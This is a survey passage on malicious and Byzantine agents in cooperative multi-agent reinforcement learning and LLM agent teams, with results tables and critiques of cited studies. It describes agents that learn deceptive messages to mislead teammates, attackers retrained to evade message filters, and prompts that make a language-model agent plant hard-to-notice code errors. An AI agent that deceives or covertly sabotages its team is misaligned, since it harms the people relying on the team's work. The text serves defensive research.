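If a designer tells every agent to send its position, a false message is one that gives the wrong position. But in learned communication, nobody decides what messages mean. Each agent's network produces a vector of numbers, and training adjusts senders and receivers together until the vectors help the team earn reward. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* that neither agents nor people can recover the original information from such messages. An experimenter can compare a suspicious vector with the one an honest agent would have sent in the same situation, but teammates can't, because they don't see what the sender saw.

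The system of Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a vector reaches a neighbour's policy. Each agent j turns its observation into a vector xⱼ and sends it to the agents within range. With one round of messages, agent i computes

uᵢ = σ(xᵢ H₀ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xⱼ H₁)

Here sᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from j to i, H₀ and H₁ are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A final network turns uᵢ into action probabilities. With more rounds, agents pass on what they have received, so a vector can influence agents outside its sender's range.

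Suppose four neighbours each send a single number, and the receiver's log-odds of turning left are twice the average. If all four send 0.5, the receiver turns left with a probability of 73%. If one of them sends −2.5 instead, the average drops to −0.25 and the probability to 38%. With forty neighbours, the same false number would only lower the probability to 70%, and the liar would have to send −29.5 to bring it down to 38%. Having a small share of malicious neighbours therefore offers some protection if there is a limit on how large a number each neighbour can send, and much less if there isn't.

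### A selfish agent among cooperative ones

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, then froze it, replaced one member with an agent that maximized only its own reward, and trained that agent. Finally, they resumed training the cooperative agents alongside it.

The selfish agent's update is unusual. With φ for its parameters and A for the estimated advantage to itself, it is

φ ← φ + α A Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z)

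where z stands for all agents' observations, ∇ is taken with respect to φ, and the sum includes the other agents. Their action probabilities depend on φ because they depend on the selfish agent's messages. If a teammate turns away and the selfish agent profits, the update changes the messages so that the teammate becomes more likely to turn away next time. Computing this requires access to the teammates' networks during training.

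They used three tasks on grids:

- In coverage, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles, and an agent earns a point for entering a cell that nobody has visited.
- In split coverage, six agents start in the left half of the grid, but only cells in the right half earn points.
- In path planning, 16 agents move through a small warehouse where two agents can't occupy the same cell, and each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal.

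The selfish agent makes up 17% of the team in the first two tasks and 6% in the third. The table gives the average return of an honest agent, followed by that of the selfish agent:

| Task | Clean team | Selfish agent, no messages | Selfish agent with messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
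| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The second and third columns of results separate the damage done by actions from the damage done by messages. In path planning, each honest agent lost about 1 point to a selfish agent that couldn't send messages, which is well within the variation between episodes. When the selfish agent could send messages, each honest agent lost another 19 points, so messages caused about 95% of the damage.

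In the coverage tasks, the share is smaller, at 60% and 70%, probably because the clean figures are not comparable with the rest. The coverage grid has about 346 free cells, so six agents could hardly average 67.1 points, which would total 403. Five agents would total 336, and the total return in the other three conditions is between 332 and 339. The same calculation gives about 265 in all four conditions of split coverage. The clean team therefore apparently had five members, or someone divided the total for six agents by five. Either way, the first drop in return seems to come from sharing the cells with one more agent, and nearly all the harm from the messages.

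The messages' effect depends on the task. In coverage, they reduced the five honest agents' reward by 65 points in total and raised the selfish agent's by 58, so they mostly transferred reward from the honest agents to the selfish one. In path planning, they reduced the honest agents' reward by about 287 points and raised the selfish agent's by only 20. The selfish agent wasn't trained to hurt the others, but its reward didn't penalize doing so.

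Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps of the cells covered so far and false goals. In the coverage tasks, the teammates' internal estimates of the covered area also became wrong, so the messages did mislead them. The false reconstructions alone would not show this, because the selfish agent could have adopted a different code.

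The deception disappeared in another experiment, where the selfish agent had half of the grid to itself and so had nothing to gain from deceiving the others. It could still communicate with them, but its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

Retraining undid nearly all the damage. In coverage, the selfish agent earned 32.9 points, less than it had earned without sending any messages, and the honest agents got almost all the rest. They had learned to act differently when they received its messages, so their policies had changed. The experiment also fills three cells of the two-by-two test, apparently with the same attacker in both cells that require an attacker. In path planning, for example, adapting to the attacker raised an honest agent's return by 18.2 points.

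The experiment did not include a test of the retrained team with an honest agent back in the selfish agent's place. If the other agents had learned to distrust every message from that position, they would ignore good information, and the attack would have done lasting harm. The experiment also did not include training a new selfish agent against the retrained team. When Gleave and colleagues ran that kind of test in two-player games, the new attacker won at least as often as the first.

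### Attackers that keep acting normally

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, also isolated the effect of messages, by having the attacker keep its original action policy and change only what it sends. The attacker either adds a learned perturbation to its normal message or blends the two. Its reward is the negative of the team's, with a small penalty for messages that differ greatly from the normal one. The teams are frozen, and the attacker doesn't need access to their networks.

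They attacked three communication methods, with a randomly chosen attacker and five seeds in each case:

- CommNet, which averages all messages, played a hunting game with three predators. At least two of them had to act together to catch prey. One malicious predator (33%) cut the return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did.
- TarMAC, in which receivers learn how much attention to pay to each message, controlled cars at road junctions. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map with up to five cars, and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a hard one with up to twenty.
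- NDQ, which learns to send as little as possible, controlled teams of three in StarCraft. Its win rate fell sharply on both maps.

The drop on the hard road map is uncertain because the 95% interval under attack, about 81% to 96%, includes the clean result. In the hunting game, the attacker had no obvious effect at the start of its training, when its perturbations were still random noise, so a test that used only random messages would have made CommNet look safe.

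None of these experiments includes an attacker that sends nothing, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from missing information and how much from false information. On one of the StarCraft maps, only a scouting unit can see where the enemy is. If the attacker controls the scout, the team might lose the battle just because the scout sends no messages.

### Filtering and reconstructing messages

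Because the attacker's actions look normal, a defence has to work on the messages. Xue and colleagues trained a filter with two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network replaces suspicious messages with estimates of the originals. The simulator supplies the correct labels and the original messages for training.

With the filter, CommNet's return rose nearly to its level without an attack. TarMAC's success rate rose to 96.4% on the easy map and 93.2% on the hard one, and NDQ won about 60% and 55% of its battles. Replacing either part of the filter with random choices gave poor results, so both were necessary. But the second network works on one message at a time, so it can only restore information that the message still contains. A perturbed message may still contain enough of that information, but a message that the attacker replaced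 entirely would contain none.

The filter was also vulnerable to an attacker that adapted to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker again, CommNet's return fell by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. They therefore trained a population of attackers and filters. In each round, a new attacker learns to beat the current mixture of filters, and a new filter learns to withstand the current mixture of attackers. Compared with a single filter, this raised the expected return by a modest 2% to 11% in the hunting game and StarCraft. A stronger attacker could still exist outside the population.

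In further StarCraft tests, two members of a team of four were malicious. The attackers needed fewer training steps to become effective, and the filter needed many more to restore the team's performance. The filter still worked with half the team malicious because it had learned from labelled examples what malicious messages look like, so it didn't need honest messages to outnumber false ones.

### Voting over subsets of messages

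In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) sought a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker sends. In a team of N agents, the victim receives N − 1 messages, and an attacker may change up to C of them arbitrarily. The defence trains a policy that reads only k randomly chosen messages at each step. After training, the agent runs this policy on every group of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median of each component if actions are continuous.

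With nine agents, the victim receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two senders lie, 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one lie, so honest pairs are the majority. If three senders lie, only 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs are honest and 18 contain at least one lie.

Reading one message at a time is safer because each lie can then spoil only one vote. With eight messages, the honest senders win five to three against three liars, tie against four, and lose against five. In general, a defence that reads messages singly (k = 1) needs the number of liars, C, to be less than (N − 1)/2. Reading messages in larger groups requires still fewer liars.

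In a large team where a fraction p of the senders lie, about (1 − p)ᵏ of the groups of k senders contain no liar. To keep this share above one half, p must be below 29% for pairs, 21% for groups of three and 7% for groups of ten. Smaller groups therefore give more protection, but the agent has to decide from fewer messages.

Changing the rule for combining messages wouldn't remove the need for an honest majority. Suppose four senders report food to the north and four report food to the south. The receiver would get the same messages if the honest and lying senders swapped roles, so without evidence of its own it can't know whom to believe. The filter of Xue and colleagues avoids this problem only if future lies resemble the ones it was trained on.

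Having a majority of clean groups isn't always enough either. For discrete actions, the proof requires the winning action to have more votes than there are contaminated groups. With two liars and messages grouped in pairs, 13 pairs are contaminated, so the winning action needs at least 14 votes. If all 13 support a bad action, at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs have to agree on a single alternative. The chosen action is then one that some clean pair supports, though it may not be the best one.

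For continuous actions, the guarantee is that each component of the action lies within the range of what the clean groups suggest. This is reassuring when some suggest driving at 40 miles an hour and others at 50, but it can allow a crash when they suggest different ways around an obstacle. If 7 clean pairs suggest passing on the left, 8 suggest passing on the right, and the 13 contaminated pairs suggest going straight ahead, the median action is to drive straight into the obstacle.

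Voting works best when honest messages overlap, so information that only one agent has causes another problem. Each message appears in just 7 of the 28 pairs, so the other 21 can outvote the only teammate that has seen the food. Consensus learning had the same difficulty when only one robot could detect an unsafe bridge.

### How the vote performed

Sun and colleagues tested pairs of messages in two tasks, with five seeds. In one, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. In the other, ten distributors share information about customer demand. The attacker misleads a single victim. Its simpler attacks send random messages in the food task and permute, swap or flip the real demand figures in the distributor task. A stronger attacker uses reinforcement learning in both tasks to find messages that lower the victim's return. An agent's actions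 don't affect the others' rewards in either task, so all the damage comes through messages.

An ordinary policy's return dropped sharply under attack. Against trained attackers, it was sometimes lower than that of an agent that had learned without any communication, so receiving malicious messages can be worse than receiving none. Training with attackers present didn't help. The voting policy earned about as much with one or two attackers as with none, as the theory predicts, and still did better than the other policies with three. These results appear only as plots, without exact figures for the remaining loss.

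Only part of the benefit comes from voting. Even when the agent read one random pair of messages at each step and took no vote, it earned much more under attack than the ordinary policy did. With two liars among eight senders, both senders in a random pair are honest 54% of the time, so reading fewer messages helps by itself.

Both main tasks use messages whose content the designers fixed in advance. Sun and colleagues tested learned messages only in a side experiment, in which agents look at different parts of a handwritten digit and decide together which digit it is. The vote also kept classification reliable there, while trained attacks badly misled the undefended agents. In October 2026, Song and colleagues still used the same voting method as a baseline for robust communication.

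*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that defences are restricted in complex situations if they assume a limited number of bad messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) shows how an attacker can use access to the team's networks to choose the messages, victim and timing of an attack. Results for a randomly chosen sender may therefore understate what such an attacker can do.

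### Finding the faulty traffic lights

A defender can try to identify the agents that send bad messages instead of making the other agents withstand them. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, tested this on simulated traffic lights, with one agent at each junction of a grid of 25 or 100 junctions. The agents use an existing method for learning which neighbours to listen to in each situation, and their policies stay fixed.

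A hidden 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents become Byzantine during evaluation. In one attack, they always show the same traffic signal phase, and in another, they coordinate on a common phase. In the other two, their observations of traffic are inverted or noisy. These corrupted observations can affect the attackers' messages as well as their actions, but the attackers don't design malicious messages.

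The detector gives each agent a suspicion score based on two kinds of evidence:

- It sorts all observations into eight typical situations and records how the agent moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one phase produces an unusually simple pattern.
- It measures how far the agent's choice of neighbours departs from the method's default expectation that each link is active with a probability of 0.2.

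An algorithm called Isolation Forest then repeatedly splits the agents into groups at random. Agents that end up alone after only a few splits are outliers and get high scores.

The main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Byzantine agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the three malicious shares for the detector that combines both kinds of evidence, and for a simple check for unusual observations:

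| Attack | Combined, 25 lights | Simple check, 25 lights | Combined, 100 lights | Simple check, 100 lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted observations | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Noisy observations | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Fixed phase | 0.592 | 0.337 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Coordinated phase | 0.607 | 0.380 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

The combined detector works well on the large grid when attackers behave rigidly, but it is close to guessing against noisy observations on either grid. A simple check of whether messages are consistent does better than the combined detector against both noisy and inverted observations on the large grid. On the small grid, the check does better against inverted observations and about as well against coordinated attackers.

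Detection was most accurate when the malicious share was smallest. On the large grid, the AUC reached 0.982 for both fixed and coordinated phases when 10% of the lights were Byzantine. The averages over all three shares imply that the mean AUC across the 20% and 30% shares was about 0.87 for fixed phases and 0.84 for coordinated ones. On the small grid, a version that used only behaviour patterns scored 0.917 against 10% coordinated attackers, but had an implied average of 0.44 at the two higher shares, which is worse than guessing. A few attackers that behave alike stand out, but a larger group may start to look like a normal part of the population.

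### Knowing how many agents to flag

A ranking doesn't provide a cutoff between honest and Byzantine agents. Murimi gives the detector the true malicious share, and it flags that fraction of the agents, starting with the most suspicious. With 10 coordinated attackers among 100 lights, the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged agents that are Byzantine, with recall, the fraction of Byzantine agents that are flagged. The two are equal here because the detector flags as many agents as there are attackers, so on average it caught 7.8 of the 10 attackers and wrongly flagged 2.2 honest lights.

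A city wouldn't know how many of its lights were attackers. In a network of 100 lights, a detector set to flag 10% would flag ten honest lights if there were no attackers, and would miss at least 20 attackers if there were 30. Murimi acknowledges that real use would need a calibrated threshold or an estimate of how common attacks are. The AUC doesn't depend on the number flagged, so it is a fairer measure of the evidence, but an operator couldn't use it to decide which lights to switch off.

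The results are averages over up to five random seeds for the detector, not over independently trained traffic policies. The small grid also has only two or three attackers at the 10% level, so a single mistake changes the scores a good deal.

Murimi gives no figures for how much the attacks slowed traffic, so it isn't clear whether the attackers the detector missed were the harmful ones. Ranking the lights by reward gave an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every condition, probably because the lights share a reward that reflects traffic across the whole grid.

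The proposed response is to cut the communication links of traffic lights that a detector flags as faulty. When tested, this didn't meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one condition with noisy observations it caused statistically significant harm. A faulty light also still controls its junction after its links are cut, so it can keep blocking traffic. When the detector flags an honest light by mistake, the neighbours lose that light's reports.

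## Large comparative tests of what changes the damage, 2022 to 2025

Most papers on malicious agents test one kind of attack on one or two learning methods, and their results are hard to compare. Larger studies run many combinations in one framework, so they can vary the attack, the task, the learning method and the training settings one at a time.

### Three attacks on two algorithms

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put together what they believed was the first test suite to attack cooperative learners in several ways. They trained QMIX and MAPPO teams on two SMAC maps, one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side and one with eleven marines on each side. They then ran three tests:

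- The state test shifts the numbers in the agents' observations by 0.05, in whichever direction makes the preferred action look worse.
- The reward test works during training. In each episode, it reverses the sign of the largest 10% of the team's rewards.
- The action test gives one agent to a "traitor", which learns to lower the team's result while its teammates' policies stay frozen.

The table shows win rates over 32 battles.

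| Map and algorithm | No attack | State test | Reward test | Action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers and Zealots, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stalkers and Zealots, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Marines, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Marines, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

The traitor makes up 20% of the first team and 9% of the second. Guo and colleagues note that ten trained marines beat eleven enemies almost every time, which is close to a baseline for the marine team with one agent absent. Ten honest marines and a traitor almost always lost to the same enemy. This suggests that the traitor did a lot of active harm, but training could also explain some of the difference, because the winning ten had trained as a team of ten, while the losing ten had learned to fight beside an eleventh marine that did its share. In the replays, the traitor mostly hid behind the others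 until they were dead. Testing the eleven-marine team with one idle member would show how much hiding alone harms the team.

Only the reward test changes what the agents learn. It cut the team's reward from about 20 to between 0 and 5.9 by reversing the largest tenth of the rewards, which come from damaging and killing enemies. Suppose a battle of 50 steps earns 20 points, 16 of them in its five best steps. Reversing those five turns the return into 4 − 16 = −12, while running away earns 0, so the agents learn to run away. Guo and colleagues saw agents flee, although the MAPPO marines all died anyway. A Byzantine agent could mount this attack only if it controlled the reward signal as well as its own actions.

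MAPPO withstood corrupted observations much better than QMIX on both maps. Guo and colleagues also suggest that QMIX is more robust to a traitor, but their evidence is two wins in 32 battles, and MAPPO earned a slightly higher average reward in the same test.

### 82,620 tests of disturbed teams

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a far larger comparison using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. They varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Changing one at a time gave 34 versions, which they trained on 18 tasks with five seeds each. They tested the frozen teams under 27 conditions, one without disturbance and two for each of 13 disturbances, for a total of 5 × 18 × 34 × 27 = 82,620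 tests. The study took about 230,000 hours of graphics-card time, or 26 years on a single card.

Six of the tasks involve a pair of robot hands, six involve small drones, three involve traffic, and three involve keeping the voltage steady in a power network. These are simulations modelled on real robots or built from real data, although Li and colleagues call them real-world environments.

Six of the disturbances corrupt observations, six corrupt actions, and one changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles. When a disturbance affects an agent's actions, the agent follows a mixture of two policies,

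(1 − ε) π + ε π̂

Here π is the policy it learned and π̂ is the disturbing policy, which acts at random, picks the action that looks worst at each step, or has learned to do as much harm as possible. The strength ε is 0.2 when the disturbance affects one agent and 0.1 when it affects all of them. An agent that would choose the right action 90% of the time still does so at least 72% of the time when ε is 0.2. The study therefore tests a partly corrupted agent, more like a robot with a loose connection than a traitor. (An appendix describes the learned single-agent attack as acting with probability 1, which contradicts the main text.)

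The effective share is 10% whenever all agents are disturbed. With one disturbed agent, it depends on the size of the team:

| Task | Agents | Effective share with one disturbed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 2 | 10% |
| Smallest power network | 6 | 3.3% |
| Traffic lights on a grid | 25 | 0.8% |
| Largest power network | 38 | 0.5% |

Few other experiments on actions test such small shares of faulty agents. Li and colleagues report these results as correlations and percentage changes pooled over many conditions, so readers can't tell how much return the largest power network lost because of its one faulty member.

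### Robustness and resilience

The study separates how well a team does during a disturbance from how well it does afterwards. Robustness is the average return while the disturbance u lasts:

J_robust(π) = E_u E_{s₀} E_{π,u} [ Σ_{t ≥ 0} γᵗ rₜ ]

Resilience is the average return after it has ended, starting from the state s_u in which it left the team at time t_u:

J_resilient(π) = E_u E_{s_u} E_π [ Σ_{t ≥ t_u} γᵗ rₜ ]

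The symbol E means an average over whatever is in its subscript. Both formulas average over disturbances, so a team can score well even if it fails badly under one of them.

Two cases with pairs of drones show how a team can have one property and not the other. In one, each drone has its own target, and small errors in the observations push both drones off course. They reach the right area but can't hold their positions. Once the errors stop, they fly to their targets without difficulty, so the team is resilient but not robust. In the other case, the drones share a target, and the disturbance adds more and larger obstacles. The drones still arrive, with a few minor collisions. But when a new episode starts close to the target with the extra obstacles gone, one drone accelerates too hard and overshoots, and after it turns back neither drone can settle. This team is robust but not resilient.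 (The appendix seems to have the two headings swapped.)

The overshoot happens without any disturbance. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that tests have largely focused on attacks instead of such failures.

The policies stay frozen throughout, so resilience measures whether a team can recover from a bad situation. It does not measure whether further clean training would remove harmful behavior that agents learned from a malicious teammate.

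### When a good team is also a robust one

Teams with a higher clean return also tended to be more robust and resilient, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. The correlation between severity and this weakening was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

Part of this pattern is simple arithmetic. The return under a disturbance is the clean return minus the loss. If the loss is unrelated to the clean return, the correlation between the clean return and the return under disturbance is

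σ_J / √(σ_J² + σ_L²)

where σ_J and σ_L are the standard deviations of the clean return and of the loss across teams. If losses vary a tenth as much as clean returns, the correlation is 0.995, and if they vary three times as much, it is 0.32. A high correlation under mild disturbance may therefore mean only that there was little damage to predict. The practical advice still holds. A designer who expects small faults can simply train the best possible team, but that isn't enough against a seriously hostile agent.

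The algorithms did about equally well overall, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. MADDPG adds random noise to every agent's actions throughout training, so its agents learn beside slightly unreliable teammates. MAPPO and HAPPO explore less as training goes on, so their agents come to learn beside more predictable teammates. MADDPG held up so well against single disturbed agents that including it weakened the trend with severity for action disturbances, from 0.69 to 0.37 for robustness.

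Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under noisy observations to the central critic both algorithms use. MADDPG also has a central critic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether protection carries over

A team that withstands one disturbance may fail under another. Li and colleagues measured this by correlating the results under each pair of disturbances. The correlations were lower between different kinds of disturbance (observation, action and environment) than within each kind. They were also lower between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents. They conclude that protection against small deviations by everyone may not help against a large deviation by one agent, and cite as an example M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for small deviations by all its teammates.

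The evidence for this last conclusion is weaker than it looks. The test statistic was 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, both based on 144 data points, but 12 disturbances form only 66 pairs. A full 12-by-12 table has 144 cells, so the test seems to have counted every pair twice and included each disturbance's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Counting each pair once would roughly halve both statistics, and neither would then pass the usual 5% threshold. The difference between observations, actions and the environment would probably still pass after the same correction.

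The comparison also changes both the number of disturbed agents and the strength of the disturbance, which is twice as high for a single disturbed agent as for each agent when all are disturbed. The conclusion is plausible given how M3DDPG works, but the study doesn't establish it.

Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO as an example of poor transfer between kinds of disturbance, describing it as robust to hostile actions but vulnerable to corrupted observations. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, however, EIR-MAPPO coped well with noise in one agent's observations. The two results may involve different kinds of noise, but the discrepancy shows how much a claim of robustness depends on the test behind it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, found something similar for agents that act alone. When they tested robust learning methods under 273 disturbance settings, the kind of disturbance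 a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

### Settings that change the damage

In half of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Surprisingly, sharing one network among all agents lowered clean return, robustness and resilience on average. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing keeps agents from specialising, and that a shared policy is fragile when a teammate is disturbed because it relies on all agents behaving alike.

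Sharing did help in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. In an extra check without disturbances, MAPPO earned 18.6 with sharing and 11.6 without it on a small SMAC map, but about 12,300 with sharing and 17,300 without it on a simulated Ant robot. Many attack experiments on teams use SMAC, where turning sharing off could easily hurt the team's performance badly even without an attack.

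Several other changes helped on average:

- giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy
- replacing the standard activation function with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through when a unit would otherwise be switched off
- turning off generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was
- turning off PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets

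These results come from changing one setting at a time, and the benefits don't always add up when settings are combined. When Li and colleagues analysed the best combination for each task, the higher critic learning rate still helped, but Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE received slightly negative weights. Turning off GAE also cut MAPPO's clean return on the running robot HalfCheetah from about 19,300 to 6,600.

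Early stopping means keeping the version of a team with the best combined score for clean return, robustness and resilience, rather than the last version. It raised robustness by 13.62% on average, and clean return and resilience by less than 3% each. Part of the gain comes from the selection rule itself, which uses the same measures it is meant to improve. But the result also shows that a team's robustness can keep changing after its clean return has levelled off.

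With the best settings for each task, clean return rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. Li and colleagues calculate these percentages as

(R_tuned − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained)

where R is the return in the relevant test. If the default team had barely learned its task, a small improvement becomes a large percentage. They also chose the settings by the same three measures, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

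A team that is more robust in this sense may still lose more to a disturbance. Suppose an untrained team earns 0 and a default team earns 10, or 8 when disturbed. With the average gains from tuning, the default team would earn about 15.3, or 10.8 when disturbed. Its robustness would improve by about a third, but its loss would grow from 2 points to 4.5, or from 20% of its undisturbed return to 29%. The tuned team earns more in both conditions, but the result doesn't show that tuning reduces the damage a faulty agent does.

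### More attackers, or better-placed ones

The large study never varies how many agents are disturbed, apart from the choice between one and all. Much of the same group did so for fully hostile agents in a second paper. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated battle between two large armies, trained one army, froze its policies, and replaced some of its members with trained attackers. The table shows the army's average return over five seeds when they picked these members at random and when they searched for the most damaging ones:

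| Army size | Attackers | Malicious share | Picked at random | Most damaging found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 298 | 288 |
| 64 | 16 | 25% | 97 | 72 |
| 64 | 32 | 50% | −153 | −214 |
| 144 | 18 | 12.5% | 731 | 611 |
| 144 | 36 | 25% | 250 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 | 50% | −1,809 | −2,580 |

The return always falls as the malicious share rises, but not in proportion. When attackers are picked at random in the smaller army, each extra one lowers the return by about 25 points between shares of 12.5% and 25%, and by about 16 points between 25% and 50%. In the larger army, the drop per extra attacker grows from about 27 points to 57. The same malicious share can therefore do different amounts of damage in armies of different sizes. The table includes only attacked armies and starts at 12.5%, so it doesn't show how much harm the first few attackers do.

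Testing every possible group of attackers would be hopeless, since there are more than four billion ways to pick 8 agents out of 64. The search in the last column instead adds one agent at a time, choosing whichever lowers the estimated value of the team the most. At each step, the estimate subtracts a penalty from an agent's value,

(ε + ξ + εξ) ‖Q‖

where ε is 1 if the agent is hostile and 0 if it is honest, ξ is the malicious share, and ‖Q‖ is the overall size of the agent's action values. At a share of 12.5%, the factor in front of ‖Q‖ is 0.125 for an honest agent and 1.25 for a hostile one. The search thus favours agents whose own actions matter a lot, while still counting the harm to the others. The estimates predicted the results of real attacks well, with a correlation of 0.97 in the battle.

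The most valuable targets were the soldiers closest to the enemy and, in another task where taxis look for passengers, the taxis near the busy centre. In the army of 144, choosing 18 attackers this way instead of at random made the team lose another 120 points. In the smaller army, choosing 8 this way made the team lose only about 11 more points than choosing at random, well within the variation between seeds.

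In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) target attacks on observations at the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the other agents', because those agents probably see what the whole team relies on.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) trained a team of six agents to resist free-riders, with up to four of the six defecting in training, then tested the team against defectors that had learned to exploit it. A lone free-rider did best, with an exploitation score between 1.13 and 1.60. The score fell towards 1 when two or more defected. With fewer agents cooperating, there was less for the defectors to take. The score measures how well the defectors do, not how much the honest agents lose, so a larger group of free-riders could still leave the honest agents worse off.

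## Byzantine agents among language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have put faulty and hostile agents into teams of large language models. In such a team, one agent might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. The agents often run on the same model and differ only in their system prompts, the instructions each one reads before the conversation starts. They send each other ordinary text instead of learned vectors, so a teammate can in principle check whether a message makes sense.

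In most of these experiments the honest agents are frozen, so a malicious teammate affects them only through the text it adds to their input. These experiments therefore measure damage to a conversation. Only two experiments, both from 2026, also retrain the honest agents and so provide evidence about learning.

### Ways to make a malicious agent

The simplest way to simulate a Byzantine language-model agent is to tell the model to be malicious. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, automated this with AutoTransform, which uses a language model to rewrite an agent's system prompt so that the agent keeps its role but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. However, prompts give little control over the number of mistakes. When they told GPT-3.5 to put errors into 20% of its lines of code, it put them into about 1.6%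 on average, and when they asked for 40%, it put them into about 9.5%.

The second method, AutoInject, corrupts an agent's messages on their way to the other agents, without changing the agent itself. The experimenter sets what fraction of messages to corrupt and what fraction of lines to change in each, and these together determine the effective share of corrupted content.

Researchers can also train a model further on examples of malicious replies (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning to reward it for the team's failures, as with the attackers trained against frozen StarCraft teams.

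### One faulty agent in six kinds of team

Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems with two to five agents each, so the malicious share was between 20% and 50%. The systems have three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent such as a judge compares or reviews the others' work.

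The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. The table averages over both ways of making a faulty agent and over two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Clean score | Points lost | Loss relative to clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
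| Linear teams | 61.4 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat teams | 60.9 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical teams | 60.4 | 5.5 | 9% |
| Programming | 73.2 | 22.6 | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 42.2 | 9.9 | 23% |
| Judging answers | 51.1 | 5.4 | 11% |
| Translation | 70.6 | 4.7 | 7% |

The abstract reports percentage-point drops as percentages, which makes the damage look smaller than it was. Arithmetic also looks much less fragile than programming when the drop is measured in points, mainly because the clean teams got fewer than half of the arithmetic answers right and so had fewer points to lose.

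A hierarchy's advantage is plausible because a judge that sees several answers can reject a bad one, while an error in a chain goes straight to the next agent. But only two systems represent each structure, and one of the linear systems and one of the flat ones handled only programming. The other three tasks therefore compare two hierarchical systems with one linear system and one flat one. With Meta's Llama 3.1, hierarchical teams again lost the least, but flat teams lost more than linear ones when AutoInject supplied the errors (40.2 points against 35.1).

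The damage also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main tests, the faulty agent did the work and another agent checked it or made the final decision. Huang and colleagues also tried corrupting the agent that hands out the work in two systems, and this did more damage in both. In one hierarchical team, 14% of the arithmetic answers were correct when the solver and critic were faulty, compared with 2% when the solver and planner were faulty. A hierarchy may therefore offer much less protection when the fault is near the top.

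An honest agent working alone scored 48.0 on average with GPT-3.5. The teams scored 52.8 without a faulty member and about 43.5 with one, so a team with a faulty member did worse than the lone agent. The same was true with GPT-4o. Hierarchical teams, however, did about as well as the lone agent or better, even with a faulty member.

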